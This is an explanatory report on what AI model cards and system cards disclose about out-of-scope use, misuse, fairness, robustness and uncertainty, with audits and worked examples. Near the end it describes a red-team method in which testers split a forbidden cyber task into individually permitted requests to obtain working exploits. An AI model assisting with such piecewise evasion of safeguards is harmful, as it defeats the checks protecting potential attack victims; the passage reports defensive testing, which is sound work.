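# Misuse, Out-of-Scope Use and Uncertainty in AI Model Documentation: What Is Left Out and Why

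## What model documentation is, and which parts of it decide whether a model should be used

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or code on request, usually publish a written description with the model. This may be a model card, a system card, a technical report or a README file, and large developers often publish more than one of these. Release documentation means everything a developer publishes to describe a model at release.

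A hospital or software firm choosing a model must at first rely mostly on the developer's documentation, because it did not train the model, seldom knows what data went into it, and cannot easily repeat the developer's tests. That documentation can run to hundreds of pages, but only some of it could change the decision.

### Kinds of release documentation

A model card is a short structured document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its details, intended use, evaluation and limits. Hugging Face, a public platform where anyone can upload a model for others to download, hosts more than a million model cards. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card is the README.md file in the model's repository, a text file with some metadata. READMEs have long been customary in software projects. According to *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a README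 serves as the project's entry point and usually contains an overview, instructions and terms of use. Uploaders don't have to write a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of about two million models on the platform, found that 67% had one and that the median card was about 238 words long.

A technical report is longer than a model card. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), model cards give "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance, while technical reports are "similar to academic papers" and give more detail on capabilities and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

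System cards are longer release reports, mostly from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. They cover a model together with its safeguards and safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Meta, whose researchers argued that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone. Meta wrote 22 system cards for general users, mainly to explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Frontier developers' cards are different; OpenAI, for example, describes its GPT-5.6 card as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate safety risks before deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeds 200 pages. Developers also revise these reports. Within three weeks of publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected the card's scores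 on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

The terms "model card" and "system card" are used loosely, so a reader cannot infer from a document's title what it contains. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a system card as a description of a system's properties and risks, but notes that model cards often discuss system components and system cards often discuss models. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* uses both terms for Anthropic's report within a few lines.

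You also can't tell from the title who wrote the document. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among a developer, who writes the code and runs the training, a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or an ethicist, who understands how technology and society interact, and a project organizer. Hugging Face considers the sociotechnic necessary for the passages on bias and risk, and especially useful for the one on out-of-scope use. One person may fill all three roles, as a hobbyist who uploads a modified model presumably does. At a frontier developer, the company's own staff write the system card and run most of the tests in it. Anthropic, for example, says it ran most of its evaluations in-house, with outside testers contributing some.

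Readers vary just as much. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions and need different facts. The typical reader of a model card has more practical needs. Hugging Face's *User Studies* asked eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, what they most wanted to know about a model. They named its task, training data, biases, limitations and licence, and how to run it. The section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the parts that readers turn to first, and respondents also found it among the hardest to write.

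A model card is easy to confuse with an acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and prohibited uses, or a licence, which sets legal terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the three by function: the card provides information, the policy sets norms, and the licence allocates rights and duties. The difference matters to a buyer because a model can be legal to use for a task and still perform it badly.

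### The 2019 model card proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the model card as a record of one to two pages with nine sections. The proposal responded to cases such as that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face commercial recognition software failed to detect. Such errors came to light only after companies had put the models into use and the people harmed had complained.

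| Section | What the card's author supplies |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training approach, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Primary uses, primary users, out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary, and which of these the author tested |
| Metrics | Performance measures and the reasons for them, decision thresholds, approaches to uncertainty and variability |
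| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the author chose them, how the author prepared them |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise at least how the data divide among groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, bearing on health or safety, mitigations, risks and harms, especially fraught uses |
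| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further testing needed, other advice |

Out-of-scope uses were part of the design from the start. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the prompt for these uses on warning labels for food and toys, and gave short, concrete sample entries such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also wrote two full cards as demonstrations. In the card for a smile detector, they warn against using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs had judged only physical appearance. In the card for a classifier of toxic comments, they rule out fully automated moderation.

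Two of the nine sections cover disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for subgroups, languages or contexts instead of as one average. The author lists the groups and conditions that might matter under "factors", and explains any difference between those and the ones tested. The "quantitative analyses" section gives the results for each factor alone and then for intersections such as older men or younger women. The demonstrations show why separate results are needed. The smile detector's reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An early version of the toxicity classifier performed poorly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", though a later version largely fixed this.

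The proposal's "metrics" section includes a separate prompt on uncertainty. The card's author should explain how much the figures could vary, for example with a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and how they estimated that range, such as by averaging five runs. Mitchell and colleagues considered this especially important for disaggregated results. Splitting a test set into subgroups leaves fewer examples in each, so a gap between two groups is more likely to be due to chance. Their smile detector card has 95% confidence intervals throughout.

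The paper has no separate prompt for deliberate misuse, so an author would have to raise it under "risks and harms" or among the fraught uses. It mentions adversarial testing only in the closing discussion, as a separate tool that could complement model cards. Its examples are narrow models with one task each, whereas a generative model will produce output for almost any task. Tang and colleagues argue that this difference undermines assumptions behind the older frameworks. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty.

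### What makes an item decision-critical

The nine sections include both the developer's name and the error rate for older men, but the error rate matters far more to someone deciding whether to use the model. A piece of information is decision-critical if some plausible value of it would change whether or how a reader uses the model. The definition refers to plausible values because the reader does not yet know the actual one. An error rate that turns out to be low was still decision-critical if a high one was a real possibility and would have led to a different choice.

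An invented example shows what such an item is worth. A company is considering a model for its customer service. It would gain $100,000 by deploying the model, but lose $400,000 if the error rate in one of its customers' languages is high. The company puts the chance of a high error rate at 30%. If it declines the model, it gains and loses nothing.

| The company's course | Error rate low (70%) | Error rate high (30%) | Expected value |
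|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without knowing | +$100,000 | −$400,000 | −$50,000 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the error rate, then choose | +$100,000 | $0 | +$70,000 |

Without the fact, the company should decline the model, and it gets nothing. If the model card states the fact, the company can deploy in the good case, decline in the bad one, and expect $70,000, so that one line is worth $70,000 to it. If the developer leaves that line out, the company bears the loss. Its caution protects customers from harm, but seven times out of ten it turns down a model that would have served it well.

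The loss takes another form if the chance of a high error rate is only 10%. Deploying without knowing the error rate then has an expected value of $50,000, so the company deploys, and one time in ten it loses $400,000. Knowing the error rate would raise the expected value to $90,000, a gain of $40,000. The loss changes from one form to the other when the chance of a high error rate is 20%. At that point, deploying without knowing the error rate breaks even, and knowing it is worth the most, $80,000.

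In general, write U(a, x) for the payoff of option a when the unknown fact has the value x. The worth of learning the fact before choosing is

E[max over a of U(a, x)] − max over a of E[U(a, x)],

where E is the average over the values the reader thinks possible. The difference is zero when a single option is best whatever x turns out to be, and positive otherwise. An item is decision-critical for a reader when the difference is positive.

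If the company could switch the model off for only the doubtful language and still earn $80,000 from the rest, it would do that while it didn't know the error rate. Learning the rate would then be worth $14,000, less than before, because the company could keep the language switched on if the rate turned out to be low.

Accounting has a similar concept, materiality. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. They add that what counts as material depends on the reader, which is also true of model documentation. If none of a company's customers write in the doubtful language, the company doesn't need the model's error rate for that language.

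Much of what developers publish does not help a reader decide whether to use a model. Optimizer settings and hardware hours help another laboratory repeat the training. The number of layers in the network may interest an engineer, but it does not help a buyer who would make the same choice for any plausible number. Which details matter depends on the reader. A model's size is decisive for someone who must run it on a laptop, but not for a customer who rents access over the internet. A card's popularity also does not show which contents matter for the decision to use a model. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, found that the card contents associated with popularity were those that help a practitioner understand what a model is, try it, trace it to related work and cite it.

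Five items are decision-critical for a wide range of readers:

- **Out-of-scope use and foreseeable misuse.** An out-of-scope use is one, often well meant, for which the developer did not design or test the model. Foreseeable misuse runs contrary to the intended purpose, in ways that ordinary human behaviour or known bad actors make predictable.
- **Operating conditions**, the settings, safeguards, inputs and human oversight under which the developer measured the reported behaviour or expects it to hold.
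- **Fairness limits**, the groups, languages or contexts for which the model works worse. Disaggregated evaluation brings these to light.
- **Robustness limits**, the points at which performance falls off when someone rewords the inputs, when they drift away from the test data, or when an adversary chooses them.
- **Quantified uncertainty**, a numerical statement of how far a reported result could be from the true value.

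The list could include other items, such as the licence, since one that forbids commercial use rules a model out for a company. But most developers state their licence, and they supply the five items here much less reliably. Among the 100 model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories were present in over 90%, and safety-critical ones often in fewer than half.

### Absent, mentioned, or documented in usable detail

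Checking only whether a subject appears is a crude measure, however, because a developer can raise it without giving readers anything to act on. An item is absent when the release documentation has nothing on it. It is mentioned when the documentation covers the subject but includes nothing that could affect which option is best for the reader. It is documented in usable detail when readers can use the information to work out which option is best in their own case.

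Suppose the company in the invented example reads in the model card that quality differs between languages, which it already suspected. The warning might raise its estimate of the probability of a high error rate from 30% to 40%, but the company would decline the model at either figure, so the warning is worth nothing to it. It would be more useful to report the error rate in the language concerned, on messages like those the company's customers write, with the number of test messages and the model's settings. Even a statement that nobody had tested the language would help, because the company would then know to run its own test, and a conclusive test would be worth buying at any price below $70,000. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that authors who cannot determine a risk should record that they considered it and that it remains unknown.

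Real documents contain sentences much like the invented one. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes "Output quality varies by language." The section on multilingual performance gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on a test in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but no figure for any single language. The average would be the same if 41 languages scored 95.5% and the last one 32.5%. Nothing suggests that the model is so uneven, but although the card mentions fairness across languages, a reader who plans to serve Yoruba speakers cannot rule out such a gap. Google DeepMind (2026) includes a "Known Limitations" section in its July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about their surroundings, and there refers readers to the card of another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

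The same Anthropic report also has items in usable detail. On a benchmark of legal work, Claude Fable 5.1 met every grading criterion in 19.09% of 1,235 tasks, plus or minus 0.92 points, although it met 90.81% of the individual criteria on average. Anthropic adds that the production safeguards were on, that the model ran at its highest effort setting, and that its test software offered fewer tools than the public version. From this, a law firm can expect drafts that are mostly right but seldom complete, and plan for a lawyer to check each one. OpenAI is similarly specific about jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker writes to get around a model's refusals. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of attacks and explains that it tested GPT-6 Astra without the additional safeguards that protect the public product. One document can thus contain items in all three states.

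Someone has to read a passage with a use in mind to tell whether it gives usable detail or only mentions a topic. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing a test procedure, observed failures or the conditions under which safety breaks down. A keyword search will count such a disclaimer as a disclosure. *Learning From the Best* used a keyword check on 18 popular cards and found material on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them, so at most 12 explained those things well enough to act on.

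## How often the items are missing

Estimates of the share of model cards that describe unsuitable uses range from under 10% to about 60%. The audits covered different documents in different years, and some accepted a heading alone while others required a paragraph beneath it. Their findings are more consistent on which kinds of information developers leave out most often.

### Hugging Face cards in 2022 and 2023

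*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. More than half of the platform's 74,970 models had no card, but those with one accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program sorted each card's sections by topic, using keywords in the headings and text.

| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most-downloaded models |
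|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The gap between the first two rows was growing. After controlling for model type, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by almost 0.3 points.

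They then used a second program to group similar sentences, and labelled the groups by hand. Among "uses" sections that contained any text, 58.2% described the task the model was built for. Only 8.1% mentioned misapplication, which covers out-of-scope use and malicious use. Some authors put similar warnings under "limitations" instead, where 11.6% of sections had a disclaimer, such as a statement that a medical model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, with no results for subgroups.

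Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, drew a random sample of 378 cards from July 2022. Two of the researchers compared the cards' sections by hand with those of the 2019 proposal. They found an "intended use" heading in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of all cards had the heading with nothing under it, which leaves about one in five with any text on the subject. "Ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations" each appeared in one card (0.3%).

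In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) looked for ethics-related passages in 2,347 model cards and READMEs. Most came from the 2,000 most-downloaded Hugging Face models of December 2023, and the rest from GitHub. They filtered these by keyword, removed near-duplicates and irrelevant documents, and read the remaining 265. Of these, 26.8% named out-of-scope uses and 21.1% named malicious use or misuse. All 265 already discussed ethics, so the shares across all model documentation are presumably lower. In 33 documents, the discussion of ethics was minimal, and 21 of those were Hugging Face cards that kept the template's section headings.

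Much of the documentation was also too vague to use. Of the mentions of bias in a model's output, 38.3% were generic, while 21.6% concerned gender and about 10% race. A few cards were far more specific. One, for a model that detects toxic comments, has a table of its performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. About a third of the advice to downstream developers (anyone who builds on the model) was also generic, such as recommending "appropriate" measures.

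Gao and colleagues also checked how accurate their keywords were. They read samples of the documents selected by an early version of the filter and found that 36.2% of the Hugging Face cards and 61.3% of the GitHub READMEs were irrelevant. The word "private", for example, matched "private discussion channel". After dropping the two worst keywords, they read 121 documents that the filter had rejected and found only two that belonged in the set. A broad keyword search therefore tends to overcount relevant documents, but the documents it rejects are usually irrelevant.

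### Popular models in 2025 and 2026

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 85.0% stated a licence. Safety-related content appeared in 75.2%, and a reference to an acceptable use policy in 21.2%.

The 75.2% appears to come from a keyword search that used broad terms. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "synthetic" counts towards obscene or abusive content. A card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" and "synthetic training data" would register in both categories. The search found the first category in 256 of the 500 models, but this doesn't show that half of the cards discuss those risks.

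The result for the other quarter is firmer, because a card without any of the words "bias", "harm", "privacy", "security" or "capabilities" is very unlikely to warn about misuse or unfair results. So 124 of the 500 most popular models had next to nothing on safety in their cards, although a linked paper may have covered some of it.

Chae and colleagues counted 21.2% of the 500 models as having a usage policy. They left out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because the models' cards and licences don't refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500, so including the policy would have raised the share to 40.4%. The lower figure is more useful here because it describes what readers of the card would learn, and a policy they don't find can't affect their decisions.

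Among the 500 popular models in the newer data, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords on a card. The developer's identity was a better guide, with Meta's and Google's cards using many such words and Qwen's few. In the 2022 data, cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards on the platform, including those for many hobby projects. The two results need not conflict, because a link between popularity and detail that holds across the whole platform can easily disappear within its top 500 models.

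*AI Transparency Atlas* gives higher figures for the items themselves. Of its 100 Hugging Face cards, roughly 60% included out-of-scope use, roughly 60% included bias and fairness, and about 65% included safety evaluation. Among the safety-critical categories with a figure in the paper's text, only interpretability, at about 20%, is below half. The paper's summary that such categories "often fall below 50%" is therefore too pessimistic if it refers only to presence. It better fits the finding that cards frequently mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. The cards span many types and sizes of model, but the paper doesn't say they were chosen at random, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

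### What thirteen companies disclose

A buyer dealing with a large developer can consult its policies, technical reports and websites as well as the model card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) considered all of these. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with a written definition of what earns the point. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the result.

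The companies scored 69% on average for their acceptable use policies, but 37% for the mitigations built into the model and 32% for risks. All 13 publish a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Evidence of how the model behaves is much scarcer, especially evidence that an outsider could check:

| Companies, out of 13, that published | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation | 12 | 4 | 3 |
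| The code and prompts needed to repeat it | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The code and prompts in the lower row matter to a buyer because they reveal the settings behind a score. Without them, the buyer can't tell whether its own way of running the model resembles the developer's. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being good at the task.

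The Index's best-known result is that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Much of this fall could come from changes in the Index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had made some of the others stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but now it must list the capabilities that it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. The mix of companies and the source of the information also changed. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, which often contained facts they had never published before. In 2025 the researchers compiled six of the reports, and these scored around half as much as the seven that companies wrote.

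Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions removes part of the problem. Seven of them scored lower in 2025. The published figures give the size of the change for eight of the nine, and those eight fell by less than six points on average. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, but IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells models to businesses, gained 16.

The strongest evidence of decline comes from individual disclosures that disappeared. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how human reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned the users responsible. The system card for o3, the OpenAI model in the 2025 edition, contains little more on this subject than a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed the categories of content it restricted, including unqualified medical, legal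 and financial advice, but Wan and colleagues found no similar list for Llama 4.

### Frontier developers' reports side by side

The companies' scores on particular topics are more informative than their totals. These six show the range:

| Company and model | Total, out of 100 | Risks | Model mitigations | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
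| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Google's total is six points higher than OpenAI's, but OpenAI disclosed considerably more about risks and mitigations. Google comes out ahead because 34 of the 100 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about these. The total is therefore not useful to a hospital that cares mainly about safety evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty (a scheme that pays people who report flaws) and its data deletion policy.

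Reports also differ in emphasis. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined the documentation of five models from 2025. Google's report on Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety evaluations. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, the risk that useful knowledge can also be used to cause harm. Meta's documentation of Llama 4 gave much of its space to environmental footprint, compression and fine-tuning. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside organizations, and Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 had the most detail on how the model behaves as part of a larger system.

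By September 2026 the reports had become very long but were still hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Some reports had dozens of quantitative tests and others had a handful. Even when two developers used the same benchmark, they might have run different subsets of its tasks, given the model different tools, or let it reason for longer.

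This creates a gap for buyers that an audit of single documents can miss. Two developers may each report robustness in detail, but if one tested a fixed list of attacks and the other let an attacker adapt to the model's replies, the buyer still doesn't know which model is harder to break. Campsie and colleagues point out that a developer's own test is not necessarily bad, since developers often write new tests because the old ones no longer capture the risks that worry them.

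### Why the audits disagree

The figures on permitted and unsuitable uses show how much depends on what an auditor counts:

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Misapplication, among "uses" sections with text, 2022 | 8.1% |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | Any text under "intended use", among 378 cards, 2022 | about 21% |
| Chae and colleagues | A reference to an acceptable use policy, among 500 popular models, 2026 | 21.2% |
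| Gao and colleagues | Out-of-scope uses, among 265 documents that discuss ethics | 26.8% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Out-of-scope use, among 100 varied cards, 2025 | about 60% |
| Wan and colleagues | Permitted and prohibited uses, published anywhere by 13 companies, 2025 | 100% |

None of these rows contradicts another. The first and fifth measure the most similar things, and they may differ mostly because they cover different models. Among the 100 most-downloaded models in the 2022 data, misapplication came up in 44.6% of the "uses" sections with text, which is much closer to 60% than to 8.1%.

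The definition of a category can matter even more. One 2022 audit found limitations in 17.4% of cards, while the other found "caveats and recommendations" in 0.3%, though both teams studied the same platform within three months of each other. The first team accepted relevant keywords anywhere in a card. The second matched sections to the 2019 headings, so it would probably have missed a paragraph on limitations under another title. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. How the cards are processed can also change a result. Liang and colleagues removed tables, code and images before analysing the cards, which may have lowered their figure for evaluation, since developers often put test results in tables.

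The largest disagreement is over xAI, which scored about 80% in *AI Transparency Atlas*, among the best providers, but 14 out of 100 in the Index, level with Midjourney at the bottom. Besides reading the 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* ran an automated pipeline on 50 models, for less than $3 in total, and xAI's 80% comes from that pipeline. For each item, the pipeline searches the web for relevant documentation, then three language models grade the item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority grade is used.

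One reason is that the two teams looked at different models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, while the review of frontier documentation for the *Atlas* covered the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025. xAI's documentation probably improved in between. Even so, Campsie and colleagues describe the later Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive model card, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 80% the year before.

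Different weights explain less than one might expect. The *Atlas* assigns 49 of its 100 points to safety evaluation, critical risks and mitigations. xAI scored zero on risks and on model mitigations in the Index. If those results carried over to the *Atlas*, xAI would score only 51 even with full marks on everything else.

Meta allows a more direct comparison because both studies cover Llama 4. *AI Transparency Atlas* also puts Meta in the group at about 80%, in the caption to its chart of providers. In the Index, Meta scored 31, with 20% for risks and zero for model mitigations. A newer model can't explain that gap, so the remaining explanations are the choice of items and the strictness of the grading.

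Some evidence suggests that automated grading is too generous. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports. It searched well, on average finding additional information for 13 indicators per company and missing information that the researchers had found for 8. But it also returned material that only looked relevant, and in many cases only an expert could tell the difference. The *Atlas* does not compare its three graders with human ones. A majority vote helps when graders make independent mistakes, but three language models reading the same search results may well make the same mistake.

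Human scoring also has weaknesses. After companies responded to their draft scores, the average rose by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company that doesn't take part may therefore end up with a score several points too low. That error is serious when two companies have similar scores, but small compared with a gap of 66 points.

The meaning of a high score depends heavily on how the items are weighted. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives out-of-scope use 3 points out of 100, fairness and bias 3, adversarial robustness 2, and resistance to jailbreaks 4. It has no item for statistical uncertainty or for the conditions under which a result holds. A developer could omit all of these and still score 88, more than any provider's average. The weights also affect which gaps look worst. The paper's list of the largest deficits begins with deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible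 200 points. They could lose at most 150 on out-of-scope use, so it could lead the list only if almost every developer left it out.

It is also unclear which subsections the pipeline graded. The paper's text repeatedly refers to 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. If the pipeline graded only 23 of them, the scores can't have been calculated from the published weights without some adjustment.

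### Findings that hold across methods

Developers report what a model can do more often than what could go wrong with it. Among the large companies that human scorers assessed, 12 published capability evaluations and 4 published risk evaluations. In the reading of 100 varied cards, over 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% covered out-of-scope use. These studies have different faults, so the pattern is unlikely to come from any one method. The finding that vague warnings are common is similarly well supported, because people who read the documents in full reported it independently.

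Developers document the technical side well on Hugging Face, where authors filled in the training section most often. Among the 13 companies, however, the properties of the training data were the least transparent topic, at 15%. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. A closed model's report can therefore contain little about either its construction or its risks.

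The audits provide only indirect evidence on two of the five decision-critical items, uncertainty and operating conditions. No audit counted how often developers state the uncertainty of their results. The 2019 proposal put that information under "metrics", and only 6.9% of the 378 cards from 2022 had such a section, so few of them can have followed the proposal on this point. No audit counted operating conditions either. The closest evidence is that two companies published the code and prompts behind their capability evaluations, and one did so for its risk evaluations.

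## Out-of-scope use and foreseeable misuse

Audits of model cards often count well-intentioned out-of-scope use and deliberate misuse together. A patient who trusts a chatbot's diagnosis and a swindler who uses the same chatbot to write scam letters are both using it in ways the developer did not want. A warning might change the patient's mind, but the swindler would ignore it. To document either kind of use well, a developer has to distinguish four terms.

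### Four terms and what each depends on

| Term | What puts a use in this class | Example for a translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The developer designed and tested the model for it | Translating news articles |
| Out-of-scope use | The developer did not design or test the model for it | Translating medical records |
| Foreseeable misuse | It runs contrary to the intended purpose, but ordinary behaviour or known bad actors make it predictable | A busy clinic hands patients machine-translated dosage instructions that nobody has checked |
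| Prohibited use | The developer forbids it in a policy or licence | Translating scam letters |

A use cannot be both intended and out of scope, but the other categories can overlap because they depend on different facts. Whether a use is out of scope depends on the developer's design and tests, whether it is foreseeable depends on how people behave, and whether it is prohibited depends on what the developer forbids. The clinic's use is both out of scope and foreseeable, and it would also be prohibited if the developer's policy banned unreviewed medical translation.

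"Tested" here means tested to see whether the model does the job well enough. Developers also test models on tasks they forbid, such as breaking into computers, to find out how dangerous the models are. A high score on such a test doesn't make the task an intended use.

### From machinery to the EU AI Act

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" came into AI law from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for committees writing safety standards, has defined it since 1999 as use the supplier did not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 has almost the same definition. A typical case would be a worker who reaches past a machine guard to clear a jam.

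Under the directive, a manufacturer must consider such behaviour when designing the machine and writing its instructions. The instructions must warn against the wrong uses that experience has shown might occur. A manufacturer therefore has to find out how people really use its machines, though it doesn't have to imagine every possible abuse.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, keeps this structure. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The addition of other systems matters when a second program acts on a model's output before anyone has read it.

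The Act's definition of intended purpose is also relevant to model cards because it covers the provider's promotional and sales material as well as its instructions and technical documentation. A company that advertised a chatbot as a companion for lonely people would struggle to argue that emotional reliance was unintended, whatever it wrote in the card. However, both definitions concern AI systems, and a developer that releases only a model may not know what systems others will build from it.

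Product safety law mostly concerns misuse by careless, hurried or inexperienced users. For generative models, foreseeable misuse also has to include deliberate abuse, because a tool that writes convincing text in any style is attractive to criminals.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone with depression talks to a general chatbot every night instead of seeing a therapist. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card that Claude is no substitute for professional advice or medical care and that it does not intend Claude to diagnose or treat any condition, which puts treatment out of scope. The use is also foreseeable. OpenAI clearly anticipates something similar, because it tests GPT-6 Astra for emotional reliance among users under 18 and trains the model not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

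Support can gradually become treatment even when each conversation, such as one about a bad day at work, is ordinary use. The published tests mostly concern moments of crisis. When Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, 99.30% of its replies were harmless through the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. On Anthropic's own website, where standing safety instructions precede each conversation, the figure was 100%. These results are reassuring, but they cover only single replies. A counselling service can't learn from them whether people who rely on the model for months recover, or whether they put off seeing a doctor, and a card could state that nobody has tested this.

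In the second case, an asylum officer has no Pashto interpreter and conducts the interview through a general translation model. The model is unsuitable in this setting because the transcript becomes evidence, and a wrong date can make a truthful applicant look like a liar. But a card that gives the model's intended use as "translation" seems to allow this, since the officer is using it to translate.

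The same error rate can pose very different risks in different settings. Suppose the model changes a name, a date or the identity of a speaker in 2% of answers, and that these errors are independent. A traveller who asks one question has a 2% chance of encountering such an error, while an applicant who gives 60 answers has a 70% chance (1 − 0.98^60) of encountering at least one. A scope statement that names only the task doesn't distinguish between these uses. The applicant, who bears the consequences, didn't choose the model and will probably never see its card.

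The third case is a writing model that drafts a letter in a bank's name for a fraudster. The model may do this very well, so a warning that it is unfit for the task would be false. A bank or an email provider needs to know how readily the model complies and what the safeguards catch.

A request's purpose can be hard to determine, because a fraudulent payment reminder can read exactly like a real one. Sometimes the purpose is clear. In Anthropic's tests of influence operations, the model helped with ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but refused to write the posting schedule and backdated account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Other misuse consists entirely of permitted requests. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, its testers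 split a forbidden job into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes and explanations. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each time with the help of a weaker model. Checking messages one by one would not have caught these attempts.

### A disclaimer beside a usable warning

The asylum case also shows how a disclaimer differs from a warning. Meta's 2022 model card for NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, contains a fairly specific statement. The table places it between two invented ones.

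| Statement in the card | What an asylum office can decide |
|---|---|
| Invented: "Translations may contain errors. Please use responsibly." | Nothing, since this is true of every translation model |
| NLLB-200, paraphrased: a research model, not for production use, legal or medical text, or whole documents; its output cannot serve as certified translation; quality may fall on inputs longer than 512 tokens | Not to use the model for interviews or written statements |
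| Invented: "Not for interviews that produce evidence. In 300 recorded Pashto interviews, the model altered a name, date or speaker in 2% of answers." | Not to use it for the transcript, but possibly to use it for booking appointments, where staff can confirm the date on a calendar |

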